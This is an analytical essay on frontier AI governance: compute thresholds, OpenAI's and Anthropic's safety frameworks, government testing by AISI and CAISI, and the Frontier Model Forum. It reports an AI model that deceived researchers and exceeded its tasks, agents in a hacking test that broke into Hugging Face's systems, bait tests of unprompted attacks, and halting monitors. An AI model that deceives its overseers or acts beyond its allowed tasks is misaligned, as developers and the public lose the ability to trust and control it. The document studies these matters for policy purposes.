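The arguments for a compute threshold are mostly practical. Developers plan their training runs carefully, so they know roughly how many operations a model will take before they start, whereas they can test for dangerous abilities only once a model exists. Training at that scale is also expensive, so any developer that crosses the threshold can probably afford to comply, and universities and small companies can be sure that the rules do not apply to them. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to look for much the same qualities in any new definition: simplicity, an early answer for developers, and a result that outsiders can verify. A compute threshold is simple and gives developers an early answer, but it is hard for outsiders to verify because companies disclose so little.

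Even Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that nobody has found a better trigger among the properties of models. They would cover companies instead, for example those that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research and development. SB 53 partly does this with its revenue test, but a company must still train a model with more than 10^26 operations before the law applies. How much the weakness of compute as a proxy matters depends on what crossing the threshold triggers. If a harmless model crosses it and the developer has to publish some documents, little is lost. Under a licensing law, the same mistake could keep a useful product off the market. The more serious error under a disclosure law is to miss a dangerous model that stays below the threshold, because the public may hear nothing about it.

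The federal government has since kept the term "frontier" but dropped the compute threshold. Trump's Executive Order 14409, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), creates a "covered frontier model" category and tells agencies to set its threshold with a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. This is closer to the white paper's original idea because it tests for a danger directly, though only for one of the four. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* criticises the benchmark's secrecy. A developer planning a training run can also no longer calculate whether its model will qualify, and has to ask the government. This uncertainty affects companies little for now, because the scheme is voluntary and the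 order disclaims any licensing power. It would affect them much more if Congress attached duties to the same definition.

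## From company scaling policies to government-backed commitments

A compute threshold determines which developers a law covers, and the law's requirements come largely from safety frameworks that developers had already written for themselves. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

A typical framework has five steps: name a severe risk, set a capability threshold, test for it, apply safeguards and decide whether to continue. OpenAI applied all five steps to a model called Astra in the summer of 2026 and published a fairly full account.

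### One threshold from start to finish

The risk in Astra's case was hacking. OpenAI also tracks the risks of biological and chemical weapons and of AI that improves itself. For each risk, the company writes a threat model, which describes how a model's abilities could lead to severe harm, and sets two thresholds. A model is "High" if it significantly worsens existing dangers and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent, according to the excerpts in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

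OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a model as Critical for hacking if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal.

Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In sessions led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the host computer, and went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra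 met its Critical threshold. The threshold's definition requires "many" systems and the published examples cover only a few, so the company either applied it cautiously or had more evidence than it released.

What a threshold triggers depends on its level. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too, even if the company never plans to release it. This mattered in practice. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company reported that it had decided on August 7 that Astra might be Critical, and that many Astra training and testing jobs were still on hold while staff moved them to more secure systems. It had already paused some training for two weeks after AI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company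 that hosts AI models. (Astra was not involved.)

The safeguards had to address both malicious users and misbehavior by the model itself. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests. In tests designed to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. At first, only a small group of testers had access to its most advanced hacking abilities. To see whether the model would misbehave unprompted, OpenAI gave it very hard hacking tasks and left nearby security systems as bait. Astra never went for the bait, while GPT-5.6 Sol did in 56 percent of tests. OpenAI also added automated monitors that can halt a model in the middle of a task. It estimated that monitoring research and training work increased the computing required by about 20 percent.

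At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on September 3, less than four weeks after the company first thought it might be Critical.

The threshold is reasonably exact, but the standard for release is that OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI does not give a number for what counts as sufficient. The model failed to refuse about one in twelve of the disallowed test requests. Other layers of protection might well have caught them, but OpenAI itself judged whether the combined protections on its own product were good enough.

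### Who thought of it, and who asked for it

The July 2023 White House commitments covered testing and reporting, but they did not set a level of danger at which a company would stop. A company could therefore test a model, find it dangerous and release it anyway without clearly breaking its commitments.

The safety research group METR, then called ARC Evals, introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The original policy grouped those safeguards into increasingly strict AI Safety Levels. According to GovAI, Anthropic would pause if a model was about to need a level that the company couldn't yet provide.

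No government had required such a policy. The British government then asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit. OpenAI dated its paper October 26, less than a week before the summit, and also used it to report on its White House promises.

In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, as a few companies had already done, and four more joined later. In the strongest clause, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company would set for itself. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, for which OpenAI (2025) prepared a report on its progress toward the commitments it had made at Bletchley and Seoul.

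Researchers supplied the idea, one company wrote the first full version, and governments provided an audience and a deadline. The deadline probably mattered a good deal. METR's first comparison of these policies, in August 2024, covered three, and the December 2025 edition covers twelve. Some of the nine newcomers might have published anyway, but an international summit is a more likely cause than nine independent decisions. Governments had considerable influence on how many companies adopted such policies, though little influence on their content is visible in the public record.

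### What the twelve policies have in common

METR looked for nine elements in each policy.

| Element | Policies that include it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
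| Tests that draw out a model's full ability | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| A timetable for tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | None |

Every company promised some form of oversight and reserved a way to revise its policy, but fewer committed to elements that could force them to give up a product. Only the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 contain conditions for halting both deployment and development, which is roughly what the Seoul clause requires. These six policies are also the only ones with all nine elements.

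Ten months after the deadline, METR counted twelve published policies, so at least eight of the twenty signatories had none that it counted. This is the simplest available measure of whether companies kept the Seoul promise, and it reflects poorly on them. It is also a lenient measure, because METR recorded whether an element was present, not how strong it was.

METR came up with the idea and also chose the elements, so a company that understands safety differently will look deficient on its list. The most common concerns are biological weapons, hacking and the automation of AI research. Cohere, a Canadian developer, has only four of the nine elements, but its policy covers child sexual exploitation, insecure code and illegal discrimination, which most of the others leave out. NVIDIA's policy also covers large-scale discrimination. Both companies fall short of the template partly because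 they included the kind of harm that Wang found missing from SB 1047's definition of safety, so it would be unfair to attribute their scores simply to carelessness.

Policies that name the same danger can measure it against different baselines. OpenAI's High threshold for biological weapons compares the help a novice gets from a model with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely" enable an attack. On a plain reading, if a rival's product already gave the same help, a new model could cross OpenAI's threshold but stay below Meta's. If more companies used Meta's comparison, thresholds across the industry could drift upwards as models improve, without anyone rewriting a policy.

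### How Anthropic rewrote its promise

The outside ratings of these policies that CSIS cites, from SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute, mostly assess how good a company's risk management is, rather than whether the company did what it said it would. Much of the evidence on whether companies follow through comes from the companies themselves.

Anthropic gave the most candid example in October 2024, when it listed the ways it had fallen short of its first policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had changed some test tasks without updating the policy, though the policy arguably required it to. Some tests had omitted basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason in writing or try several times, so they might have underestimated its abilities. One group of tests had not been designed to demonstrate the safety margin the policy called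 for.

Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had created more than minimal risk, which seems plausible. In response, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six and replaced the fixed safety margin with informal estimates, because it thought the science was too immature for a precise margin. Both changes are defensible, but they brought the rule closer to what the company was already doing, and a regulator might have insisted that the company change its practice to fit the rule.

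The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows the policy moving mostly, though not always, towards more discretion:

- In October 2024 the company stopped treating a model's ability to copy and sustain itself as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards. Reaching that level would now prompt more tests.
- In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes. It also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before it needed them.
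- In May 2025 it narrowed the security standard for its then-highest level, so that the standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders or employees whom a foreign state had compromised. Anthropic argued that the dangers in question depended little on theft by the few employees capable of it.
- In February 2026 it rewrote the whole policy.

The most important revision is the February rewrite, in which Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone because of a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

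Two promises to delay remain, and both depend on competitors. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. Neither promise applies if several companies are close together and at least one is careless, which looks like the most likely future. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in other cases, but that does not commit it to doing so.

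The threshold for "highly capable" is also very high. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research plausibly explains a doubling in the pace of progress. In Anthropic's example of a doubling, developers in a normal year use three times as much compute and their algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective scale grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. At twice that pace, two normal years of progress would fit into one, and effective scale would grow 9 × 9 = 81 times.

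A threshold like this is hard to reach, and it is also hard to judge whether a model has crossed it. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the earlier policy's threshold for AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and relied on more subjective judgement than it would like. It has revised the new policy four times since, and two of those revisions adjusted the definition of this threshold.

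In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published the day Anthropic rewrote the policy, Holden Karnofsky (2026) expected some people to be upset at the move away from "hard commitments". He pointed out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This is a fair defence against the charge of bad faith, but it is much less help to a government that had treated such policies as a reason to wait before legislating.

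Anthropic's rewrite is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, where the promise not to develop or deploy an unsafe model made no exception for cases where competitors are careless. Anthropic could reply that signatories define their own thresholds, and so may count only the risk their model adds to that from other models. If that reply is right, the promise doesn't constrain any signatory much.

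Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, accepts that safety is a collective action problem but objects to Anthropic's willingness to lower its safeguards if a competitor crosses a threshold without them. This policy is conditional and transparent, as Mengesha wants, but it relaxes a commitment without reducing any risk. He proposes a public registry in which companies and government agencies would file in advance what they would do in specific emergencies, backed by bonds they would forfeit if they failed to act. His paper also cites climate-game experiments in which players stop contributing to a shared defence when they do not know where the catastrophic threshold lies. If companies behave similarly, vague thresholds make the race that Anthropic fears more likely.

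The rewrite did add some accountability. Anthropic (2026) presented the new measures as a way to make its decisions more transparent. It now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and about once a year it will commission an outside review of whether it followed its procedures. It must also get an outside review of any risk report that covers a highly capable model and leaves important information out of the public version. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, or a relative, romantic partner or housemate who works there. A rule that covers housemates is unusual, and it suggests that the pool of qualified reviewers is small.

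### A model that OpenAI held back

A company can hold back a model without waiting for others to do the same. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence at finishing tasks against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive researchers during tests and gone beyond its assigned tasks.

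This is stronger evidence than any policy text that internal standards can stop a product, but it has limits. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than four weeks, so OpenAI still had a new flagship to sell, and the delay hurt its business less than a long pause would have. The announcement also came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when the industry was under pressure over how its models behave and a company might reasonably want to look careful. None of this means that the safety concerns were a pretext, especially as OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before.

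The decision also fits the five steps poorly. OpenAI's published thresholds concern a model's capabilities, but the reported problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was how it tended to behave. The company had said in August that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Even an outsider who knew the thresholds well would have had difficulty predicting that this model would fail when its predecessor had passed.

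### When the law came back to the companies

Once states began to legislate, their laws could also shape company policies. SB 53 requires developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and companies have responded by writing new documents. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Anthropic also addresses legal requirements in separate documents, and its main policy uses the plain meaning of "catastrophic risk" rather than SB 53's definition.

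This counts against full co-production by the test set out earlier, at least so far. The companies produced new paperwork because of the law, but nothing in these documents suggests that a legal category changed what they consider dangerous. Anthropic does, however, argue that third parties should eventually decide which developers must make a safety case for their systems and whether that case is adequate, possibly through national regulation.

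Meanwhile, the companies are drafting the next template. On the day it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company is writing a framework to codify the practice. In a separate policy statement, it promised to work with other developers on voluntary standards "with or without government support".

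## Model evaluations and government access to unreleased models

A capability threshold has no effect until somebody tests a model against it. Developers do most of this testing, but since 2023 several governments have set up bodies to do some of it. The most prominent are Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American centre now called CAISI.

The British and American institutes began with the same name and much the same design. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, trace that design to Britain. The British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and then turned it into the AI Safety Institute, with about £100 million and dozens of researchers. The US announced its own AI Safety Institute that November, with $10 million and around a dozen staff. Neither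 institute had regulatory powers, and evaluations were central to their work.

Both bodies have since dropped the word "safety" from their names. Britain replaced it with "security". The American body became CAISI in 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump's preferred term for AI. The new names fit what the Congressional Research Service calls an apparent shift in federal policy, from safety in the sense of giving models human values to security against threats such as cyberattacks.

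### How an evaluation works

Evaluators turn an official's general worry that AI will help hackers into a claim specific enough to check. They first define a threat by deciding who attacks, what the target is and how much of the work the model does. They then build a task that resembles the threat, such as breaking into a mock company network, and run the model on it several times, because a model that succeeds once may fail on the next attempt. Finally, they interpret the score by deciding what success on a mock network implies about real ones, and report it to the developer, ministers or the public.

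No single party has everything needed to test a model's hacking ability. Security agencies know how real attackers work, and specialist firms know how to build realistic networks. Only the developer can provide a model before its release. If the model runs on the developer's servers, testers also need the developer after release to give them a version with the safeguards switched off. Anyone with an account can test the public version, but if it refuses to help with hacking, the tester learns very little about its underlying ability.

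### The Zero Energy test

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both models solved a cyber range, a simulated network on which people or models practise attacks. AISI's earlier ranges contained a weak path planted for models to find. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Zero Energy was meant to test whether a model could find its own way into a network with no planted path.

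| Step | In the Zero Energy test | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a threat | An AI model breaks into a well-defended company network without human help | AISI, in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre |
| Build a task | A mock research company's network | AISI and the US security firm SpecterOps; the National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design |
| Run the model | Repeated attempts with cyber safeguards off | OpenAI supplied the models and AISI tested them |
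| Interpret the score | The results support a "Critical" rating | AISI, using OpenAI's definition |
| Report | A public summary and a technical report | AISI |

According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the fictional company had separate Windows networks for its corporate, management and research work. Its defences included single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and security software on the machines. Each model started on a computer running Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools, with a network connection but no login details. AISI told it only its goal, which was to recover the password hash (the scrambled form in which Windows stores a password) of the research network's main administrator.

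Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median cost of breaking into the test network fell by 61 percent between the two Astra models, which OpenAI launched about two and a half months apart.

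Twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 78 to 100 percent, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence. A model with a 78 percent success rate would succeed twelve times in a row about once in twenty tries, because 0.78^12 is roughly 0.05. The difference between 78 and 100 percent hardly matters to somebody deciding whether to warn companies.

How the models succeeded probably matters more than their score. They formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that his staff had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

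AISI also listed many limits. The network had automated protection but no people or AI systems responding to the break-in. It was small, had no cloud services or real users, and its software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections, including one for stored login secrets, because they worked badly on simulated machines. The goal was to recover such a secret, so turning them off may have made the task easier. But the models might also have done better with a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide.

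The most awkward limitation was that AISI had accidentally misconfigured the range's router. This let a model forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Real networks contain many similar errors, but this one meant the models beat an easier network to attack than AISI had intended to build.

### A public test and a private yardstick

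AISI concluded that its results support OpenAI's view that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both meet the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to receive that rating, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Astra Becomes First Model to Cross Critical Cybersecurity Threshold*, and the company gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating at its launch in November. AISI, a government institute, was therefore checking OpenAI's models against OpenAI's own definition of danger. This is understandable, because AISI is a research body without regulatory powers and cannot set a binding threshold, and OpenAI's threshold was the one with consequences for the product.

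A model can qualify as Critical in two ways. One is to exploit unknown flaws in many real systems, and a test on a single simulated network provides little evidence about whether a model can do that. The other is to carry out a novel attack given only a broad goal. The test is better evidence of this ability, but only if the network counts as well defended, even though it had a faulty router and nobody monitoring it.

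Irregular, a private evaluator, was more cautious about the same model. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 100 percent on simulated network attacks and 100 percent on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 94 and 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra scored 52 percent on evasion (avoiding detection), compared with 51 percent for the older model. Irregular found no successful attacks against fully hardened targets. Both evaluators can be right, because evasion was the model's weakest skill on Irregular's tests and a range without human defenders requires only limited evasion. It is still uncertain how GPT-6 Astra would perform against a network that a competent team was monitoring, which is the case that matters for a large bank or a power company.

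This is influence in categories under the test for co-production set out earlier, and it runs mostly from the company to the state. OpenAI supplied the category, and AISI supplied evidence that a model belongs in it. AISI would influence OpenAI in turn if its work changed how OpenAI defines or tests for Critical, but OpenAI had assigned both ratings before the institute published anything about Zero Energy. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did, however, use AISI's result to urge organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

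### Access by agreement

AISI has typically tested models before their public release, by arrangement with the companies. The American arrangements are more formal. In August 2024 the US institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service, these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover all the leading developers.

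On May 5, 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of companies to five. These agreements also cover testing before and after release, and they allow developers to supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. CAISI had renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. The new terms follow directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to the announcement reprinted in OrangeSlices AI's *DOC NIST’s CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted the changes the new administration wanted, so the companies do not simply dictate terms.

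CAISI's workload grew, but its annual budget in late 2026 was the same as when it had agreements with two companies.

### Mythos and the return of federal testing

Officials had become much more worried about hacking in the months before the May agreements. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos because of its ability to find flaws in software. AISI tested a preview version that month, and it became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network.

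That first version finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later one in 6 of 10, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. These samples are small. If the two versions were equally good and shared nine successes in twenty attempts, chance would produce a gap of three or more about 37 percent of the time. Better evidence of progress came from Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten. The later Mythos beat it in 3 of 10 attempts.

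On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created the classified hacking benchmark and directed the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security to design a voluntary framework for access to the models it covers. According to the text in the Federal Register, a developer can give the government a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The government has to protect the developer's secrets and intellectual property.

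OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks after it first suspected that the model might be Critical, so a full 30-day review starting when the suspicion arose would have delayed the launch.

The order also moved influence from CAISI, which had been doing the testing, to the National Security Agency. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, has only a consulting role in designing the framework, and CAISI's name does not appear in the order.

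US officials finished the voluntary AI testing framework by their August deadline and were discussing next steps, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House did not release the document, the test metrics or a date for the first tests. The framework was still unpublished in September.

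That month the new American system conflicted with the British one. On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep the models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. A senior US official explained that "they're American companies" and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model. By Kelly's count, it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

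CAISI's reporting lines were also changing. Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre, Reuters reported in October, citing The Information. They were Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whose office later made the request about British testing. The three senior CAISI officials due to move to the White House would report to them. One White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

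In November the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story relied on two anonymous former government officials, so its details are less certain than the centre's leadership changes. The centre hired and fired a director within days in April, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has been acting director since.

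### Whether access depends on goodwill

Formally, government testers see unreleased models only if developers agree. AISI cannot demand access to a model, and both the CAISI agreements and the framework under Trump's order are voluntary. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part.

Dependence also affects test quality. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, days before its launch. At GPT-6 Astra's median of 42.6 hours per attempt, four days allow only two attempts in a row, so testers with that much time must run many attempts at once. A model that needed a week to break in would look harmless in a four-day test. Whoever sets the length of access therefore has some control over what the test can find, even if nobody intends to hide anything.

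OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have deferred to the US government in September. Nothing suggests that they had lost goodwill toward the British institute, and AISI had access to another unreleased OpenAI model within two months. Britain's access therefore depends on the US government as well as on the developers, and no agreement between AISI and a company can change that.

The American government can also pressure developers in ways that a voluntary framework does not show. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities. A company that knows this can happen has good reasons to accept a voluntary test, whatever it thinks of the testers, so its cooperation may come more from prudence than from goodwill.

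Defenders of voluntary testing reply that it gave public bodies skills and findings that regulators would otherwise have lacked. The British record supports much of this. In eight months, AISI went from a weakly defended range that one model could sometimes beat to a hardened one that took five months to design, build and secure. It has also used models for defence. In a two-week exercise, its staff used several frontier models to search a staging copy of AISI's own research platform for errors. They found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. A ministry that only read companies' reports would be unlikely to learn how to do this.

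The claim that nobody else could have obtained the findings is harder to defend. OpenAI had announced months earlier that Astra was exceptionally good at hacking, and Irregular had tested it too. AISI added a second opinion from a body that does not sell the model, along with cost figures and a frank list of faults. A regulator with the power to demand models could have hired the same people and produced the same report. The EU's AI Office, which Araujo and colleagues describe as combining regulation with evaluation, shows that one body can do both. The advantage of voluntary access was speed, because Britain could begin in 2023 without waiting for a law.

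Araujo and colleagues also report a criticism that the institutes' close and productive relations with industry might affect their impartiality. Zero Energy cannot settle this, because the institute's finding agreed with the developer's. A more revealing case would be if AISI told a developer shortly before a launch that its model was more dangerous than the developer had said, and then published the finding. An institute that needs access to the developer's next model has a reason to hesitate to do this. OpenAI has asked American policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which could mean that it wants a credible tester or that it prefers one without regulatory powers.

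### What secrecy changes

There are decent reasons to keep the tasks in a hacking test secret. Published tasks could help attackers, and a developer that knows them could train its model to pass, or to fail if failing keeps it outside the covered category. These reasons do much less to justify withholding the terms on which companies take part or the date testing begins.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. Because AISI disclosed its faulty router, any reader can discount the result accordingly. A classified benchmark could contain a similar fault, and only a few people with security clearances could notice it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes the related criticism that the National Security Agency both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with no outside check.

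The proposed remedy is to bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. They have secure facilities and do not depend on money from developers. The government would still make the final decision. This would probably catch technical errors, and it would ease the worry that testers are too close to companies. It would do less to reduce political pressure, since these centres work under contract for the Defense Department and some of the agencies they would be checking.

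Some critics of CAISSI's new reporting lines told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Both outcomes are plausible, and published results would help show which is happening. If the centre reported that a model was dangerous and its developer had to respond, that would support the more optimistic view. But the centre has stopped publishing, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is finding problems that officials ignore, finding none, or doing little testing.

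Secret findings can still be useful. An agency can privately warn a power company about what a new model can do, and Trump's order also set up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute fixes. The defence that testing builds public skill therefore still partly holds, because that skill may exist inside the government. But secrecy removes the benefit to anyone who has to judge the arrangement from outside, including legislators. In August, Congress began asking why the centre's reports had stopped, while its members were considering bills that would make such testing compulsory.

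## The Frontier Model Forum as a boundary organization

In July 2023, the same month as the White House commitments, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded a joint safety body, the Frontier Model Forum. Their joint announcement, published by Google as *Frontier Model Forum*, lists its tasks as identifying best practices, advancing safety research and sharing information among companies and governments.

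The Forum publishes guidance on the same subjects as the new laws, so its independence matters. Its guidance deserves more weight than the opinion of six companies if the Forum is a boundary organization in Guston's sense, a body that serves and answers to both science and politics. If it is closer to a trade association, officials should read its guidance as they would any other industry submission.

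### Who runs it and who pays

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, the category for business leagues and chambers of commerce. According to its *Our mission*, members fund the Forum through fees and their representatives sit on its board, and the Forum does not lobby. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, came from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

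Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, which brought the membership to six. The Forum's membership criteria now define a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. The 2023 definition required a model to exceed the most advanced existing models, which, read literally, no existing model could do. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, an applicant must also publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release, and promise at least three years of financial support. A company therefore has to accept the founders' view of the problem before it can join.

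The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) shows revenue of $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025. The 2025 figure averages half a million dollars per member and is less than a third of CAISI's budget. The report gives no staff count but lists the six directors, one from each member company. At least four of them have job titles in policy or public affairs, and none has a title in safety research.

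The founders also promised an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives". The Forum repeated the promise that October, as Reuters (2023) reported. Neither the Forum's annual report nor its current description of its governance mentions such a board.

### What it produces

The Forum mostly publishes short issue briefs and longer technical reports on biological risks, hacking, the security of model weights and the design of safety frameworks. By March 2026, the Forum had added a workstream on nuclear risks.

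The Forum also helps pay for research through the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million initiative that began in late 2023 with money from the four founding companies and the philanthropic donors Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, and the Packard and McGovern foundations. The first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients, and the second, in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11. An outside body, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund at first. When Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Forum took over.

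In March 2025 the Forum's members signed an agreement to share three kinds of information: weaknesses in models, such as ways around their safeguards; threats from people trying to gain access to models or manipulate them; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Lawyers and technical staff had spent about a year on the agreement's scope and legal protections, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members have since exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, which are repeatable ways around a model's safeguards.

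### Guston's three criteria

*Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, Clark and colleagues, 2000) records the criteria Guston set out at the December 1999 workshop. A boundary organization gives people from science and politics the opportunity to make and use shared objects. It involves people from both worlds, along with professionals who often mediate between them, and has distinct lines of accountability to science and to politics.

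The accountability requirement comes from principal-agent theory, which studies how one party (the principal) delegates work to another (the agent) who may know more and want something different. A boundary organization is an agent with two principals. Guston's example is the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress until 1995. It answered to both Democrats and Republicans, so neutrality was its safest strategy. On this theory, answering to opposing authorities makes an organization stable.

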